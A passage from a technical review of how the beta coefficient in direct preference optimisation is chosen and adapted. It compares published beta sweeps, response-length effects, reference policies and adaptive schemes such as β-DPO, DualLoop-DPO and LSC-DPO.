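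Their explanation is that DPO's penalty applies to a whole response. Since Δ is a sum over tokens, 10 nats spread over 200 tokens count the same as 10 nats on a single token, but the second case makes that token 22,000 times less likely. This could plausibly explain why performance collapses suddenly, but the evidence is a correlation. They did not hold the end-of-sequence token's probability fixed at low beta to see whether the answers recovered.

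### Smaller sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Many recent papers that use DPO for one task report a short sweep of beta in an appendix. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained a model on legal preference data. *DiffCoT* (2026) used a DPO loss to improve mathematical reasoning, and *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) adapted a model to nursing notes. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) applied DPO to Janus-Pro-7B, which both generates images and answers questions about them.

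| Task and model | Date | Betas tried | Best | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal preferences, Ministral-8B | September 2026 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 | accuracy 70.1, 71.8, 73.7 and 72.9% |
| Maths problems, Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B | January 2026 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 cost 1.2 to 3.0 points, 0.15 cost 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Nursing notes, Mistral | October 2025 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.05 | perplexity 14.20, 13.98 and 14.12 (lower is better) |
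| Questions about images, Janus-Pro-7B | March 2026 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.1 | scores differed by about 0.02 |

The table is weaker evidence for the default than it appears, because none of these sweeps included values below 0.01. They could not have found the 0.003 or 0.005 that worked best on UltraFeedback.

In the legal sweep, three seeds of a later model with the same settings varied by about 0.6 points, so the 3.6-point loss at β = 0.01 is unlikely to be chance, but the 0.8-point difference between 0.1 and 0.2 could be. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* attributes the loss at 0.01 to the model losing its ability to follow instructions, which lowered its marks for conciseness. The learning rate mattered at least as much as beta, since raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ lowered the score by 4.3 points.

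The results don't support the claim that 0.05 is a "robust optimal configuration" for the nursing notes. The three perplexities differ by at most 0.22, with a reported spread of nearly 3 around each, and the significance tests compare each beta with the model before DPO, not with the other betas. Perplexity is also a poor guide to whether nurses would prefer the model's notes, because it measures how predictable a text is to the model. In the Janus sweep, DPO produced no significant change in image quality at any beta, so the sweep can't identify the best one.

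Comparisons of beta can also mislead when the learning rate was tuned at only one of the values, because this favours that value. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, with the correct label as the preferred response and the incorrect label as the rejected one. It chose the best learning rate at β = 0.2, then varied beta at that learning rate and found 0.2 best by a modest amount.

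In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) ran a much denser sweep, with 13 betas from 0.0005 to 0.1 and the same recipe for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. Each run made 200 updates on batches of four pairs. Pollanen scored the models on 14 short probes that each compare the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. Mistral's average margin on the logic probes was positive only at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and slightly negative at 0.009. Llama's margin barely changed across the sweep, and Qwen's changed gradually.

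Pollanen's description of Mistral's pattern as a sharp transition rests on three logic questions, and the positive margins, 0.04 to 0.16, are about the size of the variation between random seeds (standard deviation 0.13 at β = 0.006). On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, Mistral peaked at β = 0.02 instead. Pollanen also found that logic scores were worse after 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01 than after 200 steps at 0.01 alone, and concluded that high betas do lasting harm. Ruling out the extra training as the cause would require a third run, with 400 steps at 0.01.

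### A sweep outside language

DPO needs only a policy that assigns probabilities to choices, so it can train systems that produce no text. Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026), in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, used it to train a small neural network that gathers evidence on whether an American insurer should approve a medical procedure. At each step the network either retrieves one of ten candidate passages from coverage documents or stops. A rule-based program then makes the decision from the retrieved passages alone, and the network succeeds if that decision matches the one based on all the documents.

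| β | Training epochs | Accuracy on 200 cases | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 79.5% | 11.4 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 85.5% | 11.2 |
| 3.0 | 2,000 | 92.0% | 10.6 |

Sharifullin and colleagues attribute the gain to the higher beta, which they say kept the policy close to a good reference. However, the best run also trained four times as long as the worst, so longer training may have produced some or all of the gain. A run at β = 0.5 for 2,000 epochs would show whether it did.

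Their explanation has some merit. The reference policy had learned by imitating earlier retrieval episodes, and a separate policy trained by imitation also scored 92.0%, though it always used the full 20 steps. A policy that stayed near such a reference would lose little accuracy. Beta also loses part of its usual meaning here, because each preference pair took its two actions from different episodes, which had usually reached different states. When the states differ, the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms don't cancel.

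### Why response length matters

The retrieval network's best beta of 3.0 is a thousand times the chat model's 0.003, but the two policies make very different kinds of choice. The retrieval network's Δ compares single actions, whereas a chat model's Δ sums over hundreds of tokens.

Suppose both responses in a pair have $L$ tokens, and training raises the log-probability of each preferred token by δ and lowers that of each rejected token by the same amount. Then Δ = 2δL, and a 75% preference requires

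$$\delta = \frac{\ln 3}{2\beta L}.$$

At β = 0.1 and $L = 400$, δ is 0.014 nats, a change of 1.4% in each token's probability. At $L = 20$ it is 0.27 nats, or about 32%. With a single token it is 5.5 nats, which makes the preferred token about 240 times as likely and the rejected one about 1/240 as likely. To keep δ constant, β would have to be proportional to $1/L$.

The results so far fit this pattern loosely. The best betas were 0.003 to 0.02 for chat answers in UltraFeedback, 0.05 for short Reddit summaries, 0.2 for paraphrase labels and 3.0 for single retrieval actions. *Antislop* (2025), another case at the short end, trained gemma-3-12b to avoid 1,000 overused words and phrases, using preference pairs that concern one final token. At β = 1.0, writing quality fell by less than 1%, but only 74.7% of the unwanted phrases disappeared. At 0.3 and below, quality fell markedly. When a single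 token must supply the whole margin, even a beta of 0.1 allows an enormous change in that token's probability, whereas a long answer can spread the change over many tokens.

DPO's derivation does not require δ to stay constant. The objective penalises total KL divergence, regardless of the number of tokens, so the same beta would be right for pairs of long responses and pairs of short ones if their reward differences were equal. The argument for scaling beta with length is empirical, based on the observation that a language model seems to tolerate only a certain amount of change per token before its writing suffers.

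Some direct alignment algorithms build this scaling into the loss by averaging log-probabilities over tokens instead of adding them. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, does so and also drops the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

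Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is the target margin between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. If both responses have 300 tokens, a SimPO beta of 1.0 multiplies the difference in total log-probability by 1/300, which makes it comparable to a DPO beta of about 0.003.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight algorithms on the same data, including SimPO and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), another method that averages over tokens.

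| Model and data | Best β, SimPO | Best β, ORPO | SimPO's best β divided by DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit TL;DR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 1.0 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 1.0 | 0.5 | 333 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 2.0 | 0.7 | 400 |

The five algorithms that add up log-probabilities all did best at 0.05 or below. Response length cannot be the only influence on the values in the last column. If averaging were the only difference between SimPO and DPO, these values would roughly equal the typical response length. They are the right order of magnitude and are lowest for the short summaries, but they vary fourfold on UltraFeedback, where the responses are the same for all three models.

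Removing the reference policy may raise the best beta. Liu, Liu and Cohan tested a loss with neither a reference policy nor averaging, and its best beta was 100. With a beta of 100, a preferred response that leads by only 0.05 nats has a predicted preference of 99%. Training then has little effect on a pair once the model ranks it correctly, which would explain why such a large value prevented the model from degenerating. The loss still scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (12.84 against 16.25), and its answers were twice as long.

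A beta from a published recipe can be reused only with the same loss. ORPO's original form has no beta, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Using 0.5 instead raised the length-controlled score of Llama 3.1 8B by 3.5 points.

### A stronger reference policy

The reference policy is normally the model from which training starts, but Liu, Liu and Cohan used a different one. They trained Mistral-7B as before, with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference. This stronger chat model, built on the same base, scored 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2.

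| β | Score with the stronger reference |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18.74 |
| 1 | 20.25 |
| 0.1 | 19.58 |
| 0.01 | 17.18 |
| 0.005 | 15.34 |

The best beta rose from 0.01 to 1 when the reference was a stronger model instead of the policy's own starting point. With an ordinary reference, a high beta keeps the policy close to where it began. With a stronger reference it has a different effect, because Δ is not zero at the start. At β = 1, a pair whose preferred response trails by 10 nats, relative to the reference, gets almost the full gradient weight, and a pair that leads by 10 nats gets almost none. The policy therefore mostly learns to match the preferences that the stronger model already has, and at its best it came within 0.3 points of that model.

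Using a stronger reference model did not guarantee a better result. Llama-3-70B-Instruct itself scored 34.40, but Mistral-7B scored at most 15.37 with it as the reference, and the best beta went back to 0.01. The same reference helped Tulu-2-7B slightly, with a best score of 11.17 at β = 1, whereas Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 made Tulu-2-7B worse at every beta. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that a reference must resemble the model being trained, since the successful pairings both came from related model families. Four pairings are little evidence for a rule, but they show that the best beta depends on the reference policy even when the rest of the recipe is unchanged.

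### Similar pairs and pairs with a large quality gap

The best-known evidence that beta should depend on the data comes from *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They called Anthropic HH the low-gap dataset because the two responses in each pair are fairly similar. To make a high-gap dataset, they kept each preferred response and replaced the rejected one with text from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a much weaker model than the one that wrote the original responses. They trained Pythia models of three sizes for one epoch on each dataset, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with the preferred responses in the test set.

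Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut Pythia-1.4B's win rate from about 42% to 33% on the low-gap pairs, but a higher beta tended to improve it on the high-gap pairs. The pattern was less regular on an equal mixture of the two datasets. Wu and colleagues infer that pairs of similar responses are informative and should produce large updates, while pairs that are easy to tell apart can cause overfitting and should be used more cautiously.

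The formula for the optimal policy gives a simpler explanation for part of this. A larger gap in quality means a more lopsided preference, and so a larger target for Δ. At β = 0.1, the target is 11 nats for a 75% preference and 29 nats for a 95% preference. Raising beta to 0.27 would cut the 95% target to 11 nats. If a certain distance from the reference is about right for a model, more lopsided pairs need a higher beta to keep the model within that distance.

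But replacing the rejected responses changed more than the quality gap, which Wu and colleagues inferred from the models' relative strength. It also changed how reliable the labels were. A person had compared the two responses in each original pair, whereas the new pairs kept the old preferred response as the winner without a new comparison. If Pythia's text is nearly always worse, the new labels contain fewer errors than the old ones, so a higher beta helped on what may be the cleaner dataset. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that high betas protect against noise. Wu and colleagues also say elsewhere in the paper that pairs with the smallest differences are the most prone to flipped labels.

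The origin of the responses also changed. Each high-gap pair contains a preferred response from another source and a rejected response typical of a Pythia model. DPO can therefore fit these pairs by learning to recognise Pythia's style, regardless of quality. It also lowers the probability of responses that are likely under the policy, and may shift that probability to text that appears in no pair. Either effect could make a low beta harmful even if the quality gap played no part.

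*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) also provides evidence for using a high beta when labels are noisy. Its preference pairs came from a model judging its own answers to problems, and the paper suggests that many of these verdicts may have been close to arbitrary. DPO solved 5.06% of test problems at the first attempt with β = 0.1 and 13.56% with β = 5, the best setting, though this was still below ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The sweep stopped at 5, so the optimum could be higher.

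The earlier result that noisier annotators require a lower beta doesn't apply here, because it depends on having enough data to learn the preferences accurately. With labels this unreliable, the main task is to limit the harm they do, and a high beta does this by stopping the policy early on each pair. Supervised fine-tuning did better, which suggests that these preferences were of little use at any beta.

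### Which factors the sweeps separate

| Factor | Comparison | Change in the best β | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Mistral-7B with its own starting model or a stronger relative | 0.01 to 1 | little |
| Model size | Llama 3B and 8B on UltraFeedback | 0.01 to 0.003 | Llama version |
| Starting model | Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B | 0.01 to 0.02 | base model and fine-tuning data together |
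| Dataset | Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit TL;DR and UltraFeedback | 0.05 to 0.01 | response length, fine-tuning data, evaluation, learning rate |
| Quality gap | original and altered Anthropic HH | low to high | label reliability, origin of responses |

The reference policy is the only factor shown to have a large effect on the best beta in a comparison that changes little else. The comparison of model sizes is the next best controlled, because the same learning rate won for both models, but the grid was coarse and there was only one model of each size. Changing the metric alone can also change the best beta. For the same set of Tulu-2-7B models, the best beta is 0.05 by reward accuracy, 0.02 by AlpacaEval 2 and 0.005 by policy accuracy.

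Label noise and response length are the data properties most often used to explain the best beta, but they have varied only alongside other factors. Both would be easy to test. To test noise, one could randomly flip a known share of the labels in a single dataset and repeat the beta sweep at each noise level. To test length, one could train on the same pairs with summed and with averaged log-probabilities, keeping the reference policy in both losses. SimPO and ORPO do not provide this length comparison because they also drop the reference policy.

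## Adjusting beta for each batch

If the best beta depends on the data, a training run could set beta from each batch, without a sweep. The best-known method for this is β-DPO. Wu and colleagues based it on their finding that the best beta is lower for pairs of similar responses than for pairs with a large quality gap. β-DPO raises beta when the policy already clearly separates the two responses in the batch's pairs, and lowers it when the policy does not.

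### The β-DPO rule

For each pair, β-DPO computes the implicit reward margin at a fixed baseline value β₀, usually 0.1, so that $M_i = \beta_0\Delta_i$. Using β₀ instead of the current beta keeps all the measurements on one scale. The method averages the margins over the batch to get $\bar{M}$, and maintains a moving average of these batch means:

$$M_0 \leftarrow 0.9\,M_0 + 0.1\,\bar{M}.$$

Beta for the batch is then

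$$\beta = \big[1+\alpha(\bar{M}-M_0)\big]\,\beta_0.$$

The coefficient α controls how strongly beta responds, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. Wu and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 2.0 and typically got the best results between 0.6 and 1.0.

Suppose α = 0.6, the base beta is 0.1, the batch's mean margin is 1.5 and the moving average M₀ is 1.0. Beta becomes (1 + 0.6 × (1.5 − 1.0)) × 0.1 = 0.13. A batch with a mean margin of 0.5 would get a beta of 0.07. The published algorithm updates M₀ before it calculates beta, so beta changes slightly less. For the first batch, the update moves M₀ from 1.0 to 1.05, and beta is 0.127.

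Beta stays near β₀ on average because M₀ follows the batch means so closely. If the mean margin rises steadily from 0 to 2 during one pass through Anthropic HH, which takes about 2,650 batches of 64 pairs, M₀ lags behind the mean by about 0.007, which raises beta by 0.4%. β-DPO therefore changes beta in response to differences between a batch and the few batches before it, rather than steadily over the course of training. In a shuffled dataset, those differences are mostly chance.

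### The filter

β-DPO also discards a fifth of each batch. It gives every pair a weight that depends on how close its margin is to M₀,

$$p(M_i) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(M_i-M_0)^2}{2s_M^2}\right),$$

where $s_M$ is a moving estimate of the standard deviation of the margins. It then draws 80% of the pairs at random without replacement, favouring those with higher weights. With M₀ = 1 and $s_M$ = 2, a pair with a margin of −2 has about a third of the weight of a pair with a margin of 1, and a pair with a margin of 5 has about a seventh. In the algorithm, this step comes before the calculation of beta, so that outliers have less influence on it.

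*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes the filter as removing pairs that are too easy and pairs that may be noisy. Wu and colleagues likewise say that a very high margin suggests the policy has little left to learn from a pair, and that a very low one may mean the label is wrong.

Wu and colleagues tried filters that rank the pairs in a batch by gradient size. Dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients, which are those with the lowest margins, worked better than dropping the 20% with the smallest gradients or 10% from each end. In slides from October 2024, they say they include their filter because it makes training more stable, and do not claim it as a new method.

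### Why the rule breaks down on single pairs

The same formula could set a separate beta for each pair, and Wu and colleagues considered this first. With α = 0.6 and M₀ = 1.0, a pair with a margin of −2 gets

$$\beta = \big[1+0.6\,(-2-1)\big]\times 0.1 = -0.08.$$

A negative beta reverses the training signal. This pair has Δ = −20, so the policy ranks it the wrong way round. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss would pull Δ upwards with a strength of 0.088. At β = −0.08, it pushes Δ downwards with a strength of 0.013, because the loss now falls as the rejected response gains probability. As Δ falls, the margin falls too, and beta becomes more negative. The rule gives a negative beta to any pair whose margin is below M₀ − 1/α, or −0.67 in this example.

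Wu and colleagues set no lower limit on beta in their equations or algorithm. Ecosyste.ms' *A Novel Alignment Approach based on Information Fusion View*, a repository listing that reproduces the instructions for the β-DPO code, gives the filtering ratio and the scaling factor α as the only settings that users need to specify. However, one of Wu and colleagues' experiments suggests that a limit exists. They replaced the moving average with constant values of M₀, and at M₀ = 10 the win rate was about 57%, almost the same as with the moving average. Every margin is zero at the start of training, so with M₀ = 10 and α = 0.6 the first beta would be −0.5, and the policy would learn to prefer the rejected responses. The win rate is hard to explain unless the code limits beta or the run used an α below 0.1. If the code does limit beta, beta was probably at the minimum for most of this run, which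 would mean that a constant low beta did about as well as the adaptive rule.

Averaging over a batch makes extreme values of beta much less likely. The table shows how much, assuming no filter, α = 0.6, and margins for individual pairs that are normally distributed around M₀ with a standard deviation of 2.

| Pairs averaged | Typical change in β | Chance of a negative β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±120% | 20% |
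| 4 | ±60% | 5% |
| 16 | ±30% | 0.04% |
| 64 | ±15% | practically none |

The table also shows why Lee and colleagues object that β-DPO depends strongly on the micro-batch size. A micro-batch is the group of pairs that the hardware processes at once, before the gradients are combined into a single update. Developers usually choose its size to fit the available memory and do not expect it to affect the result. The example command in the β-DPO instructions splits each batch of 64 into two steps and runs on four GPUs. The mean covers 32 pairs if the code averages margins within each step, but only eight if each GPU computes its own mean.

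Wu and colleagues compared the per-pair and per-batch rules on Anthropic HH data mixed with high-gap pairs, whose rejected responses came from a weaker model. The table gives win rates against the preferred responses in the test set, as judged by GPT-4.

| Method | 10% high-gap pairs | 40% high-gap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | 50.17% | 29.15% |
| Rule applied to each pair | 49.18% | 16.82% |
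| Rule applied to each batch | 57.68% | 34.92% |

At 40%, the per-pair rule did far worse than keeping beta fixed. It also widened the spread of margins after training, as expected if some pairs received a beta near or below zero.

The per-batch rule had the highest win rate at every mixture, but it did not make training more robust to high-gap pairs. Its win rate fell by 23 points between the 10% and 40% mixtures, compared with 21 points for fixed beta. With a higher fixed beta, the win rate might have fallen less, since higher values worked better on high-gap pairs in the earlier sweep. Wu and colleagues also describe both adaptive rows as versions of β-DPO, so the filter may have contributed to those results.

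### Separating the rule from the filter

An ablation on the original Anthropic HH data tests the rule and the filter separately, for Pythia models of different sizes.

| Method | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO at β = 0.1 | 26.19% | 51.51% |
| Dynamic β only | 27.15% | 55.19% |
| Filter only | 29.03% | 53.42% |
| Both (β-DPO) | 30.18% | 57.07% |

The filter added more than the rule for the smaller model (2.8 points against 1.0), but less for the larger one (1.9 against 3.7). Wu and colleagues suggest that a larger model can benefit from a better beta, whereas a smaller one needs more help from cleaner data. The results at 1.4 billion parameters don't fit a smooth trend, because the rule alone added only 0.7 points, while the full method added 5.9.

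These differences may not be much larger than the noise. In the experiment with constant values of M₀, the win rate was about 56% at M₀ = 5, 53% at 7 and 57% at 10, with no obvious reason for the dip. If repeated runs vary that much, a gain of 1 to 4 points from the rule is uncertain. A beta that usually stays within 15% of 0.1 would also probably not have a large effect, although beta could vary more if the code averages over small groups.

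β-DPO's largest reported advantage over standard DPO appears at a higher sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1.0, standard DPO's win rate fell to 25%, while β-DPO's was 54%. A policy that has concentrated its probability on fewer responses would also be less affected by temperature, so it would help to know how far each policy had moved from the reference.

### Results on AlpacaEval 2

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with both DPO and SimPO.

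| Model and loss | Length-controlled, fixed β | Length-controlled, dynamic β | Raw, fixed β | Raw, dynamic β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 20.98% | 23.56% | 21.60% | 20.42% |
| Llama 3, DPO | 40.44% | 43.38% | 37.38% | 38.21% |
| Mistral, SimPO | 28.50% | 30.48% | 30.56% | 32.13% |
| Llama 3, SimPO | 44.38% | 46.03% | 38.97% | 40.18% |

The length-controlled score rose by 1.7 to 2.9 points in every case, though Mistral's raw win rate with DPO fell. The Mistral baseline appears weak. For the same setup, Lee and colleagues list a plain DPO score of 26.8%, taken from the SimPO paper. That is higher than the β-DPO score in this table.

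An independent comparison in *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage for β-DPO on this benchmark. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B base models on UltraChat, then trained them on UltraFeedback. β-DPO had a length-controlled score of 16.6% on Llama and 16.4% on Qwen, compared with 19.2% and 17.2% for plain DPO. Qu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune β-DPO carefully, just as Wu and colleagues had less reason to tune DPO. The two papers also used different starting models. Even so, β-DPO's improvement over DPO does not seem to carry over reliably to a new setup.

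### Does the margin measure data quality?

β-DPO uses the margin as a sign of how different the two responses in a pair are. But the margin comes from the policy being trained, so it also reflects what the policy has learned so far. At the start of training, every pair has a margin of zero, however large its quality gap. Later on, a pair can have a small margin because the responses are equally good, because the label is wrong, or because the policy hasn't yet learned a real and important difference. Lee and colleagues examined individual pairs from Anthropic HH and confirmed that the margin does not always match the quality of a pair.

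They also argue that β-DPO gives too little weight to the pairs that confuse the model. Wu and colleagues intend the opposite, since they lower beta on closely matched pairs to allow more assertive updates. A lower beta places the optimal policy further from the reference, but β-DPO uses each beta for only one update, which is too little training to get near that optimum. The immediate effect is on the gradient. A pair at the mean of the batch whose beta is 0.07 has a margin of 0.5, so Δ = 5. Its gradient weight is 0.029, compared with 0.038 at β = 0.1, so the rule makes the update about a quarter weaker. AdamW does not cancel this reduction, because it scales each step by an average over many batches with different betas.

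Taking the margin from a separate reward model avoids relying on the policy's own margin. Wu and colleagues tried this with SimPO on Llama 3, using two reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM, to score the responses.

| Source of the margin | Fixed β | β set per pair | β set per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 44.70% | 43.84% | 45.65% |
| ArmoRM | 53.70% | 49.05% | 54.86% |

The per-batch rule gained about one point on the length-controlled score, less than the 1.7 points it had gained with the policy's own margin. The per-pair rule again did worse than a fixed beta, by almost five points with ArmoRM, so feedback from the policy's own errors can't be the only reason the per-pair rule fails.

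Another approach is to choose pairs and leave beta fixed. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a scheduler to select a subset of each batch. The scheduler is rewarded when training on that subset lowers the DPO loss, with more reward for pairs that have large margins and for pairs about which the model is uncertain. Like β-DPO's filter, it avoids pairs with very negative margins. But it favours large margins to avoid ambiguous or noisy examples, whereas β-DPO's filter tends to remove pairs with very large margins as too easy, because the model already predicts those preferences confidently.

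### DualLoop-DPO

DualLoop-DPO (Chai, 2026) adjusts beta with two feedback loops, one fast and one slow. The paper, *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, appeared at the AAAI conference.

The fast loop responds to the model's uncertainty about the current batch, measured by an entropy $\tilde{H}$:

$$\beta_{\text{total}} = \beta_{\text{base}}\,(1+4\tilde{H}).$$

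An entropy of 0.5 triples a batch's beta, which is meant to strengthen the gradient where the model is unsure. This is nearly the opposite of β-DPO, which lowers beta when margins are small.

The slow loop adjusts the base value according to a smoothed measurement of KL divergence:

$$\beta_{\text{base}} \leftarrow \beta_{\text{base}}\exp\!\left(0.01\times\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{smoothed}}-0.04}{0.04}\right).$$

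The base value rises by 1% per step if KL divergence is twice the target of 0.04, and falls by 1% per step if KL divergence is close to zero. The loop makes no change while KL divergence is within 10% of the target, and it keeps the base value between 0.05 and 2.0.

The two loops are based on different assumptions about beta. The fast loop is needed because, according to Chai, a high beta amplifies updates and makes the policy drift from the reference. But the slow loop raises beta when the policy has drifted too far, which makes sense only if a higher beta holds the policy back. The amplifying effect dominates when a pair's βΔ is below about 1.28, and the restraining effect dominates above that. In a short run, many pairs may still be below this threshold, so the slow loop could strengthen the pull away from the reference that it is supposed to reduce.

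Chai trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 300 UltraFeedback pairs for 120 steps, with four pairs per step and a single random seed. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the models' responses to 200 held-out prompts. The win rates below combine the two judges' verdicts.

| Opponent | DualLoop-DPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| Model before DPO | 87.0% |
| Fixed β | 86.3% |
| Annealed β (changed on a set schedule) | 86.0% |
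| β-DPO | 77.6% |
| ε-DPO, which sets β for each pair | 77.5% |

These margins are very large for a change to one coefficient, and there are several reasons to doubt them. When Chai chose the fixed-beta baseline, the best setting (β = 0.2) beat the original model in 92% of comparisons according to GPT-4o-mini and 84% according to Gemini, on 50 prompts. DualLoop-DPO beats the original model about as often. Two models that do equally well against the same opponent would normally be close to even with each other, yet DualLoop-DPO beats fixed beta 86% of the time.

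Chai's baseline sweep covered only betas of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.2 did best. DualLoop-DPO's entropy multiplier may have raised its beta well above 0.2, so a fixed beta of 0.5, which Chai did not test, might have done just as well. The β-DPO baseline was also at a disadvantage, because a mean over four pairs typically varies about four times as much as a mean over the 64 pairs in Wu and colleagues' default batch.

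When used as judges, GPT-4o-mini preferred DualLoop-DPO to β-DPO in 91.3% of comparisons and Gemini in 63.8%. Chai attributes the gap to stylistic differences in near-ties, but the size of the advantage still depends heavily on the judge.

In ablations, the win rate fell from 86% to 80% without the fast loop and to 78% without KL divergence smoothing. On safety prompts from Anthropic HH, the judges preferred the original model to DualLoop-DPO about 70% of the time, though DualLoop-DPO beat the fixed-beta and annealed models.

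### Lowering beta as training proceeds

Whereas β-DPO keeps beta near its starting value, the method that Qu and colleagues proposed in October 2026, LSC-DPO, lets it fall as the policy learns. They focus on the saturation factor σ(−βΔ), which shrinks as pairs become well separated, and call it the learning signal. To keep it from shrinking, they adjust beta after each batch so that the batch's mean βΔ stays near a target $z^*$:

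$$\beta_{k+1} = \beta_k\exp\!\big[-\eta_\beta\,(\beta_k\bar{\Delta}_k - z^*)\big].$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}_k$ is the batch's mean log-ratio margin and $\eta_\beta$ is the adjustment rate. For a fixed positive margin, beta settles at $z^*/\bar{\Delta}_k$. With a target $z^*$ of 0.3, beta would be 0.1 when the mean margin is 3 nats and 0.01 when it is 30. Qu and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is locally stable if $\eta_\beta z^*$ is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each correction overshoots the equilibrium by more than the previous error.

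LSC-DPO scored 22.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B and 22.1% with Qwen3-8B, the highest of the 11 preference-training methods compared. Qu and colleagues also tested three predetermined schedules for beta on Llama.

| Method | Length-controlled score | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | 19.2% | 17.7% |
| Cosine schedule | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Linear schedule | 19.7% | 18.4% |
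| Exponential schedule | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7% | 21.1% |

The LSC-DPO paper concludes that feedback from the training state matters more than simply varying beta over time. Its comparison with beta schedules supports this only if the schedules covered a similar range of betas to LSC-DPO. A schedule that ended at a higher beta would have kept the policy closer to the reference, which could explain the difference in score.

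Beta also multiplies the gradient, so keeping the learning signal high does not necessarily make the gradient larger. After the controller switched on at step 84, the average gradient norm was 73 with LSC-DPO and 90 with ordinary DPO. The controller removes the point at which training would stop. A 75% preference gives a target of βΔ = 1.1. If beta falls whenever the average βΔ exceeds 0.3, the average pair never reaches that target, and Δ can keep growing until the learning rate has decayed. LSC-DPO therefore weakens the KL penalty throughout training. The starting beta still affected the results enough that Qu and colleagues derived a further correction for it.

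Under plain SGD, lowering beta also acts partly as learning-rate decay. Kruzhilov notes that this complicates learning-rate scheduling. AdamW largely removes the effect if beta changes slowly.

### Comparisons at equal KL divergence

An adaptive method could score higher because it achieves higher quality at the same KL divergence, or because it moves the policy to a better distance from the reference policy, one that a different fixed beta would also have reached. One can distinguish these explanations by training each method at several settings, plotting quality against KL divergence, and comparing the methods where the divergence is equal.

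Chai does not compare methods in this way. Neither do Wu and colleagues, nor Qu and colleagues in their main benchmark results. Chai's slow loop measures KL divergence throughout training, but the paper does not report the final value for any model. This matters because distance from the reference policy alone can change scores by more than most of the gains these papers report. In Kruzhilov's experiments on UltraFeedback, two ordinary DPO runs had the same validation loss, but their KL divergences differed threefold and their AlpacaEval 2 scores differed by 14 points.

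Lee and colleagues come closest to the comparison needed. They trained models on Anthropic HH with DPO, ε-DPO and TR-DPO at betas of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and plotted win rate against KL divergence. TR-DPO keeps beta fixed but periodically moves the reference policy towards the current policy, so it also relaxes the penalty over time. With Llama 3, its two variants had reported length-controlled scores of 42.8% and 43.5% on AlpacaEval 2, similar to β-DPO's 43.4%. On the plot, however, TR-DPO moved further from the original policy than DPO and ε-DPO did, and it had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same divergence. The plot does not include β-DPO.

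## Adjusting beta for each preference pair

A single beta for a whole batch treats all pairs alike, although the responses in one pair may differ by a dangerous factual error and those in another only slightly in tone. Several methods therefore give each pair its own beta. This is a small change in code, since the loss for pair $i$ becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta_i\Delta_i)$. Whether training still maximises reward minus a KL penalty depends on how the method assigns the betas.

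### What a separate beta means

The derivation of DPO allows beta to differ between prompts. Replace the KL coefficient with any fixed positive function of the prompt:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Each prompt contributes its own term, so each has its own optimum, and solving for the reward gives

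$$r(x,y) = \beta(x)\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta(x)\log Z(x).$$

The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term is the same for both and cancels as before. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta(x)\Delta)$, where β(x) is the penalty per nat of divergence on that prompt.

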